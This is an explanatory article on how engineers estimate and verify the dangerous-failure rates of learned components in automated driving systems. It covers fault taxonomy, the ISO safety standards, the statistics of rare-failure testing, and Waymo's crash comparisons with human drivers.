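# Estimating and verifying the failure rate of machine-learning components in automated driving

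## What a fault is in a learned driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a road vehicle, at least under stated conditions. Current systems depend heavily on machine learning. Engineers collect recorded examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the examples well. A part of the ADS trained this way, such as a pedestrian detector, is a learned component. Learned components do things that nobody has managed to program by hand, but they also go wrong in ways that older safety engineering methods were not designed to handle. Manufacturers and regulators need to know how often they go wrong dangerously, which has proved hard to determine.

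SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road at all times, even while the system steers and controls the speed. At Level 3 the system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no such person, and Level 5 also removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends it to drive. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) covers BMW's first Level 3 system, which has a narrow ODD of motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A driverless taxi needs a much wider ODD that includes pedestrians.

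### A crossing at dusk

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, and 40 metres ahead a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb. Conventional designs respond in stages. Perception turns the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, which should include something like "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace". Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds, usually with several alternatives, since she may stop or turn back. Planning picks a path and a speed that keep the car clear of the places where she might be. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, place the learned models in perception and planning and leave control to conventional algorithms.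 Prediction is commonly learned as well.

The car travels about 14 metres a second. Under firm braking it needs about 16 metres to stop, plus another 7 if the brakes take half a second to respond, so it can stop with room to spare if it detects the woman at 40 metres. If the detector takes a further second and a half to register her, the car is still doing roughly 25 km/h when it reaches her.

Dusk makes such a delay more likely. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives two reasons why vision systems make mistakes. First, the image can be ambiguous, especially for distant objects in poor light. Second, training favours common cases at the expense of less common ones, so a detector trained mostly on daytime pedestrians will do worse on pedestrians at other times of day.

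An end-to-end network merges the stages. It takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory, or steering and braking commands directly, and it is trained on whole stretches of driving instead of images with boxes drawn round the pedestrians. If the car brakes for the woman, something inside the network responded to her or to something that tends to accompany her. No engineer chose where in the network that response would arise, and it need not take the form of an object with a position and a speed. Training can tune the whole network towards good driving, and no information is lost between stages. But testers may have no list of objects to compare with the street. Some designs also output such a list, so the line between the two architectures is not sharp.

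### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian at a crossing. The failure is that the car does not slow down in time, and the error is that the pedestrian is missing from its list of objects. The fault is in the detector, whose training left it with a weak response to dark clothing against a dark background.

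A fault can remain in a system for years without effect. Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant until an input activates it. The fault in this detector is dormant during the day. Even an active fault may cause no failure. The radar may register the woman when the camera does not, or the detector may pick her up a tenth of a second later and overwrite the error. She may also be standing on the kerb with no intention of crossing, in which case the missing entry makes no difference.

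Whether something is a fault or a failure also depends on which system is being described. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the detector has failed as a system that serves the planner, but for the car as a whole the miss is only a fault in one component. Much imprecise discussion of "failure rates" comes from switching between these two levels. For questions about crashes, it is safest to reserve "failure" for the behaviour of the whole vehicle, because that is what other road users encounter.

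Avižienis and colleagues list four means of making a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for instance through careful labelling of training images. Fault tolerance lets the system avoid failures despite the faults it contains. Fault removal finds faults and repairs them. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures and how bad the consequences will be. Stating a failure rate for a driverless car is a form of fault forecasting, and the forecast has to account for how well the other three means have worked.

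Werling and colleagues give a worked example, with numbers chosen for clarity, that connects tolerance to forecasting. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After an allowance for the limited sample, their miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the misses are independent of one another, the probability that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is

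p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. An engineer who treated the car as a sealed box would need around 100,000 faultless stops to support the same estimate, so knowledge of the design has cut the data requirement a hundredfold.

That saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose heavy spray makes two of the sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. The true failure rate would then be ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would most likely contain no such case and so would not reveal the error.

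### Why a learned fault is different

A broken part is the easiest fault to deal with. A corroded connector differs physically from a good one, the manufacturer can measure how fast such connectors wear out by running many of them, and a mechanic can replace it. A coding error, such as a planner that treats metres as feet, is present in every copy of the software from the first day, but a reviewer with the specification can find the faulty line and correct it without changing the rest of the program. The detector's weakness at dusk is also present in every car, because the whole fleet uses the same weights and the same image will normally produce the same miss, but a reviewer has far less information for finding and correcting it.

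No complete specification of "pedestrian" exists. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that rules can only partly capture such human categories and that examples have to supply the rest. Difficult cases include a person in a wheelchair, a road worker visible from the waist up in a manhole, and a life-size figure on a poster. Even so, they deny that a training set can replace a specification. A specification covers inputs that nobody has met yet, whereas a training set is a finite list that is not guaranteed to be representative and in which the dangerous cases are often the rarest. The National Academies do treat the data as the specification, but add that it will always be incomplete, so safety depends on the network behaving sensibly between its examples. On either view, the engineer who has to sign off the detector has no complete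 specification to check it against.

Kuwajima and colleagues propose a partial remedy: specifying the test data in advance. In their illustration, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and the detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. A real requirement would be far stricter. Engineers can check a detector against this kind of specification, but the specification is statistical. A detector can satisfy it in full and still miss a woman in a dark coat, so a single miss no longer proves that anything needs repair.

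A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of them, and no single weight represents something like dark coats, so engineers cannot find the fault in a line of code. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition and may well be free of mistakes. Tests can sometimes expose what a network relies on. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as its main evidence for bears. Engineers usually fix such a fault by adding examples and retraining, but this can change weights throughout the network and may cause a new fault elsewhere.

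The same classifier shows why ordinary testing misses such faults. It answers correctly as long as the bears stand in snow, so how often it fails depends as much on the mix of pictures as on the network. Likewise, a detector's error rate is specific to the streets, seasons and times of day in which it operates.

### What the two standards cover

The car industry divides these problems between two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip failing, and systematic failures, which stem from a mistake in design or software and recur whenever the same conditions do. It grades the effort each hazard requires on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. It assumes that the intended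 behaviour is safe and counts only departures from it as malfunctions. Werling and colleagues illustrate the resulting gap with potholes. If the product's definition doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, then hitting a pothole at speed is not a malfunction, and an analysis under ISO 26262 will not cover it.

To close that gap, ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. Its central term is functional insufficiency, an incomplete specification or a technical limitation that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance on that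 stretch of road led to the mistake. The two terms correspond closely to the dormant fault and its activating input in the older vocabulary. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates them because they call for different measures.

| What is wrong at the crossing | When it shows | Usual repair | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar's power supply has burnt out | From a random moment onwards | Replace the part | ISO 26262, random hardware failure |
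| The planner's code treats metres as feet | Whenever that code runs | Correct the line | ISO 26262, systematic failure |
| The detector responds weakly to dark clothing | At dusk, against a dark background | New data and retraining, a further sensor, or a narrower ODD | ISO 21448, functional insufficiency |

Werling and colleagues, who describe the approval of a real car, find the division unhelpful from Level 3 upwards. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is not possible for perception. For example, a system might be required to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate her to within one metre. No present system can do this with "probability 1", and intensive testing will always turn up violations. ISO 21448 accepts imperfect components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to derive a target for each part from a tolerable risk for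 the whole vehicle. At Level 2, the driver compensates for many of these shortcomings. Without a supervising driver, any overall rate of dangerous failures has to add up all the rows of the table, whichever standard they fall under.

Salay and Czarnecki used their own judgement to score how applicable the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 still are, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones. If the software is readable but has no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but the network is unreadable, only 26% of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97% of the testing methods. They scored these two problems separately, but a pedestrian detector usually has both.

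### From errors per image to failures per mile

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that it is safe in real use, including where the requirements were incomplete. If the requirement is to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, verification establishes how reliably the detector does so. Validation examines whether 50 metres is enough on a wet road, and whether a child on a scooter should have counted as a pedestrian. (In machine learning, a "validation set" is data held back for tuning a model, which is a different use of the word.) With a learned component, much of the work moves from verification to validation, because so much of what the component should do was never written down.

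The two checks also tend to produce numbers in different units. Tests of a detector usually report errors per image or per object, while risk on the street is measured in failures per mile, and no fixed factor converts one to the other. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and each pedestrian is in view for two seconds, or 20 images. A detector that misses 5% of the time might miss each pedestrian in one image and detect them in the other 19. Or it might detect 19 pedestrians in every image and miss the twentieth in all of them. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the car is likely to hit someone only in the second.

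A rate per mile needs further ingredients:

dangerous failures per mile = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × probability that an encounter ends in a dangerous failure).

If a car met one crossing pedestrian every ten miles and failed to react to each with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, as in the three-sensor example, crossing pedestrians alone would cause a failure about once every 900,000 miles. Both inputs are invented. Real inputs would have to cover every kind of situation in the ODD, including those nobody has thought to list.

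Well before driverless cars, there was doubt about whether anyone could supply such failure rates. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues wrote that engineers considered safety with respect to accidental development faults unfeasible to evaluate, or could evaluate it only with insignificant results, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory. A detector's blind spot at dusk is an accidental development fault. Engineers have since proposed extensive road testing, simulation, mathematical proof and structured argument as evidence, but they still disagree on what can justify a number for dangerous failures per mile.

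## Why rare failures are so hard to measure

The most direct way to limit a car's possible failure rate is to drive it a long way without a fatal failure, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. Suppose the limit is p fatal failures per mile, and treat every mile as a separate trial with the same risk. A car whose true rate is exactly p gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). Engineers who want confidence C choose n so that a car at the limit would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

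e^(−np) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / p.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The car must therefore drive without a fatal failure for three times the average distance between fatal failures for a car at the limit.

The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

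The 95% means that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 19 times in 20 and pass once. The test would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, which gives it only a 22% chance of having no deaths and passing. For a car ten times as safe as human drivers, the chance is 74%.

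The human rate is still close to the one in the RAND report. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, an April 2026 release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. At a rate of 1.10, the required distance is 272 million miles. The newest estimate, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. It is not comparable with a full-year rate, because the rate for the first half of 2025 (1.05) was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

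### One death, and a 20% improvement

A death during the test does not prove that the car is worse than human drivers, but it makes the test longer. The engineers now need the distance at which a car at the limit would have only a 5% chance of one fatal failure or none:

e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05.

The solution is np = 4.74, or 435 million miles. Permitting a second death raises the distance to 578 million miles. The engineers have to fix the permitted number of deaths in advance. If they keep driving until the record looks good enough, a dangerous car gets several chances to pass, and the real confidence falls below 95%.

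Showing that a car beats human drivers by a modest margin takes far more driving, because the test has to separate two rates that are close together. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, 6.6, and 95% confidence requires a gap 1.645 times as large, or about 11, which just matches the gap between 54 and 43. But the car's count will be above 43 about half the time, and it will then fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of passing requires 11 billion miles, which would take their fleet about five centuries. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles.

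Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances shrink. The times below are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
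| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates of billions of miles from RAND, and from similar calculations by Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection is correct and matters most for very safe cars. For a car 90% better than human drivers, the RAND formula gives a required test distance of about 70 million miles. That is impossible because even a perfect record needs 275 million miles, a figure that does not depend on the normal distribution. An exact calculation gives such a car a 92% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test that allows one death.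 For a car 20% better than human drivers, the expected deaths number in the dozens, and the approximation gives a somewhat low estimate, but the required distance is still in the billions of miles.

Most of the other simplifications favour the car. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, although a single year's count is only an estimate and the rate changes over time (it was 1.73 in 1994). They cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Their benchmark also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Excluding them would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. The formulas also assume a constant failure rate, so in effect the same software has to drive the whole distance.

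### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation engineers had met this problem decades earlier, when a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software was that reliable. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

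The two NASA researchers then looked at ways round the problem, such as extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last of those faults.

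Redundancy is another way, but as with the three sensors in the previous section, the calculation works only if the failures are independent. If three separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only when two fail together, independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A shared weakness could raise that to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. Butler and Finelli had reason to doubt independence, because in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Redundancy may well make a system safer, but showing that the system is safe enough still takes as much testing as before.

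Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record justifies anyone in expecting next. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the data. For an observer who starts with a form of complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

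t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So 275 million miles without a death give a 50% chance of another 275 million without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of another ten times that distance. This is consistent with the earlier 95% confidence, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers and still have a death in its next 275 million miles. Observers with good earlier evidence may start with a more favourable prior belief and so need a shorter test. But to reach a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe before the test that the system can run for a million hours without failure.

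The lowest failure probability that developers can justify depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing they can afford. Many readers took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit for all systems, such as one in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

Cars are an easier case than airliners. At 25 mph, the US death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a few hundred times less demanding than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli call anything between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability", so the human benchmark falls just inside the range where they think experiments can still be conclusive. A car ten times as safe would fall outside it. Larger fleets also shorten the test. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, it would take 46 days instead of 12.5 years, and commercial driverless fleets passed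 100 cars long ago. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that the RAND study examined whether test-driving could justify starting mass operation. Whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe enough is a different question, which accident statistics can answer in retrospect, as they have for most large airliners.

Testing can also show that a system is unsafe long before it could show that one is safe. If a fleet killed three people in separate crashes in its first 10 million miles, the odds against that happening at human drivers' fatality rate would be about 5,000 to 1.

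### A million images

Testing a component on its own appears to take much less time. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 10 images a second and misses a pedestrian in one image out of a million. At 36,000 images an hour, that is 0.036 misses an hour, or one every 28 hours. The zero-failure formula requires three million images without a miss to support that rate with 95% confidence, and a single camera records that many in 83 hours.

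Butler and Finelli convert between failures per input and failures per hour in the same way. For a flight control system with 10 inputs a second, their target becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The conversion treats every input as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, which is not true of images from a moving car. At 50 km/h the car moves only 1.4 metres between images. The woman at the crossing is wearing the same dark coat in the same poor light, so if the detector missed her in the first image, it will probably miss her in the second.

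The average is 0.036 misses an hour whether misses are independent or come in runs, but they are dangerous mainly when the car misses the same pedestrian repeatedly. If misses come in runs of 20, enough to span the two seconds a pedestrian is in view, the car would completely fail to see a pedestrian once every 556 hours on average, or about every 14,000 miles at 25 mph. If misses are independent, the chance of a run of 20 is 10⁻¹²⁰.

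Dependence also reduces what a test can reveal. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters. If n images show pedestrians in groups of m images each, and ρ is the correlation between misses within a group, the images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.9, a million images are worth about 55,000, and that is if every image contains a pedestrian.

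Clustering also extends beyond images of the same pedestrian. A million images amount to 28 hours of driving, perhaps in one city in one week, with three or four dusks, one of them rainy. Such a recording may contain thousands of independent trials for a weakness that depends on the shape of a particular coat, but only one for a weakness that appears only on wet roads at dusk. Nobody can work out the number of independent trials from the number of images without knowing what triggers the fault, which is usually what a test of a learned component is meant to find out.

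### The heavy tail

So far a single number has represented all fatal failures, but the same total can come from a few common hazards or very many rare ones. For example, two cars might each meet a situation they cannot handle once every 100,000 miles. The first car has 10 such situations, each occurring once in a million miles, while the second has 10,000, each occurring once in a billion miles. Both cars then drive 10 million test miles, and their engineers fix every problem perfectly the first time they see it.

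By the end, the first car will almost certainly have encountered all 10 situations and will have practically no risk left. The second will have encountered about 100 of its 10,000. Its engineers will have done ten times as much repair work but lowered the failure rate by only about 1%.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the second car's problem as a heavy tail of rare hazards. Nobody has shown how heavy the tail is for driving in general, but ordinary software has a similar one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also show how debugging slows down. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the current mean time between failures at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Engineers find and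 remove the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named a related problem the "curse of rarity" in 2024. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues use the term for testing, where safety-critical events are so infrequent in normal traffic that plain driving is an impractical test, even in simulation. Rarity also helps to explain why training favours common cases, which gives the network the least chance to learn the same events that testers have the least evidence about. An event that makes up one in a million training examples has only about a millionth of the weight in the average error that training usually reduces, so getting it wrong has almost no effect on that average.

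Ordinary situations matter as well as strange ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they argue for testing basic competence as well as extreme cases. That seems right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes could happen there even if the risk per mile were much higher elsewhere. Conditions that look ordinary to a crash investigator may also be unusual for the network, such as a dark coat at dusk for a detector trained mostly on daylight images.

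### Rarity, change and the unknown

Discussions of the billions of miles often treat three difficulties as one, though they call for different remedies. Rarity is the simplest because it is purely a shortage of data. A larger fleet reduces the shortage, as does sound earlier evidence or a simulator that produces dangerous encounters more often than real traffic does. These remedies have drawbacks. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges each outcome could be trusted.

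If a car changes during testing, the miles it drove before the change are weaker evidence, because they come from a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and they see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. Retraining makes this worse because, according to Kuwajima and colleagues, changing a small part of a learned model changes all of it. If a company released new software every six weeks and wanted 275 million clean miles for each version, it would need about 11,000 cars on the road around the clock. The world also changes, as Kuwajima and colleagues note, so a detector's error rate can rise even if its weights stay the same.

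The zero-failure formula does not require a list of hazards. If the test miles have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as later service, hazards that nobody has imagined occur at their natural rate and count towards the total. This is the best argument for plain driving over methods that start from a list of situations. But the mix has to be right and the miles have to be independent trials, and a large fleet's miles are not independent. Cars that drive in the same city on the same day share the same weather, roadworks and power cuts, so their miles are related, as consecutive images are. Ten thousand cars can cover 275 million miles in 46 days, but if those days are all in summer, the record contains no evidence about snow.

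## The case for counting crashes on the road

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fatality-free test would take 275 million miles, which seemed out of reach at the time. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle), about 50 million of them in the preceding three months. Supporters of direct measurement argue that fleets this large have made much of the older debate outdated. Researchers can divide crashes by miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers on the same streets, without knowing how a detector works or which hazards are difficult for it to detect. The crash count also reflects everything else that affects safety, including the maps and the remote staff who advise a car in a confusing situation.

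### Making the two counts comparable

Directly comparing the reported crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers is badly misleading, because the two are reported under different rules. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered any property damage. Figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports. In California and Texas, the threshold for a police report is an injury or $1,000 of damage, and many drivers don't report crashes that meet it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 7.4 per million miles, after excluding incidents such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million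 miles, so at face value Waymo's cars crashed about 80% more often.

The 2025 change brought the federal threshold closer to the police threshold but created a new mismatch. Companies must still report damage below $1,000 if their car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. No data on human drivers are collected under that rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its cars with human drivers on minor damage.

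Waymo's main comparisons count crashes with outcomes that are harder to miss: a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. A crash counts regardless of who caused it or who was hurt. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and uses the officer's classification, because the data on human drivers come from police reports too.

A 2023 NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues estimated that even among injury crashes, 32% are never reported to the police. If so, police records contain 68% of the true number, and dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68 raises it by nearly half. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark this way. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

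Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both the fleet and the national average. In 2022, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record lists its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the figure of 1.9 would make an average fleet look about 75% worse than average.

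The last step is to match the roads. Scanlon and colleagues built city benchmarks in 2024 from state crash and mileage records, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Chen and colleagues then adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars actually drive:

benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area).

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, because that is the rate human drivers would have if they drove where the robotaxis do. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but there is no equivalent adjustment for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

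The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, whose authors include researchers from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), recommends these practices for any such study. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes more generally that dividing by mileage does not by itself make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the ODD.

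### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, a 94.8% reduction, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The expected numbers for each city below come from the same calculation or from multiplying the human crash rate by the miles driven.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes, actual (expected) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo (human) | Difference in injury crashes |
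|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 (9.5) | 0.56 (1.95) | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 (33) | 0.67 (6.71) | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 (10) | 0.86 (2.49) | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 (3.6) | 0.52 (3.25) | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 (1.9) | 0.81 (6.44) | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3 (58) | 0.67 (3.77) | −82% |

With luck slightly different, a count of three could have been one or six. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method to allow for this. The upper limit is the average number of crashes, m, at which a fleet would still have three or fewer 2.5% of the time:

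e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m = 8.77.

The lower limit is 0.62, the average number of serious crashes at which three or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 271.3 million miles gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so even the upper limit is 85% lower.

That interval accounts only for chance, but recent crashes may also be missing, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it has the police report. If three were missing, the count would be six and the upper limit would still be 77% below the human rate. The two previous releases reported reductions of 92% through December 2025 (Waymo) and 94% through March 2026 (Waymo (2026)). All three percentages are consistent with the same three crashes. If the count did stay at three, Waymo's cars drove some 100 million miles without a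 fourth recorded crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance.

The data for individual cities support much weaker conclusions. In Atlanta, a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes. The published data show a "100%" reduction in Los Angeles, but they end before a July 2026 crash there described in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The car seriously injured the pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reports that in September an SUV on the wrong side of the road hit another Waymo, and its driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. If police classify both crashes as serious, the reduction will fall to around 80%. The Phoenix figure may change more. Wong's *Crash involving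 Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reports a November crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries. Because it involved two Waymo cars, a rate per vehicle would count it twice.

The largest reduction in number is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72, and 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93. The smallest percentage reduction, 48%, is for rear-end crashes, which account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes.

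Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the federal reports of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The article found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame, a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo wrote the reports, so these findings partly reflect the company's own view of events.

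### The same calculation for deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its serious category includes deaths and contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal. Published accounts describe two fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers, dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo to January 2025. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

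For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is about twice the national death rate in the previous section, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

The exact interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 96% lower than the human rate to 20% higher. The record on serious injuries makes the lower end more plausible, but that means inferring the rate of one kind of crash from another, which direct counting was supposed to make unnecessary. If fatal crashes continued at a third of the human rate, the interval would first exclude the human rate at about 400 million miles. At 50 million miles a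 quarter, the fleet would reach that total in early 2027.

### An outside count

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which US insurers fund, screened out minor crashes by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then discarded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving the automated car. For each of the remaining 736, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. An airbag deployment always qualified, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

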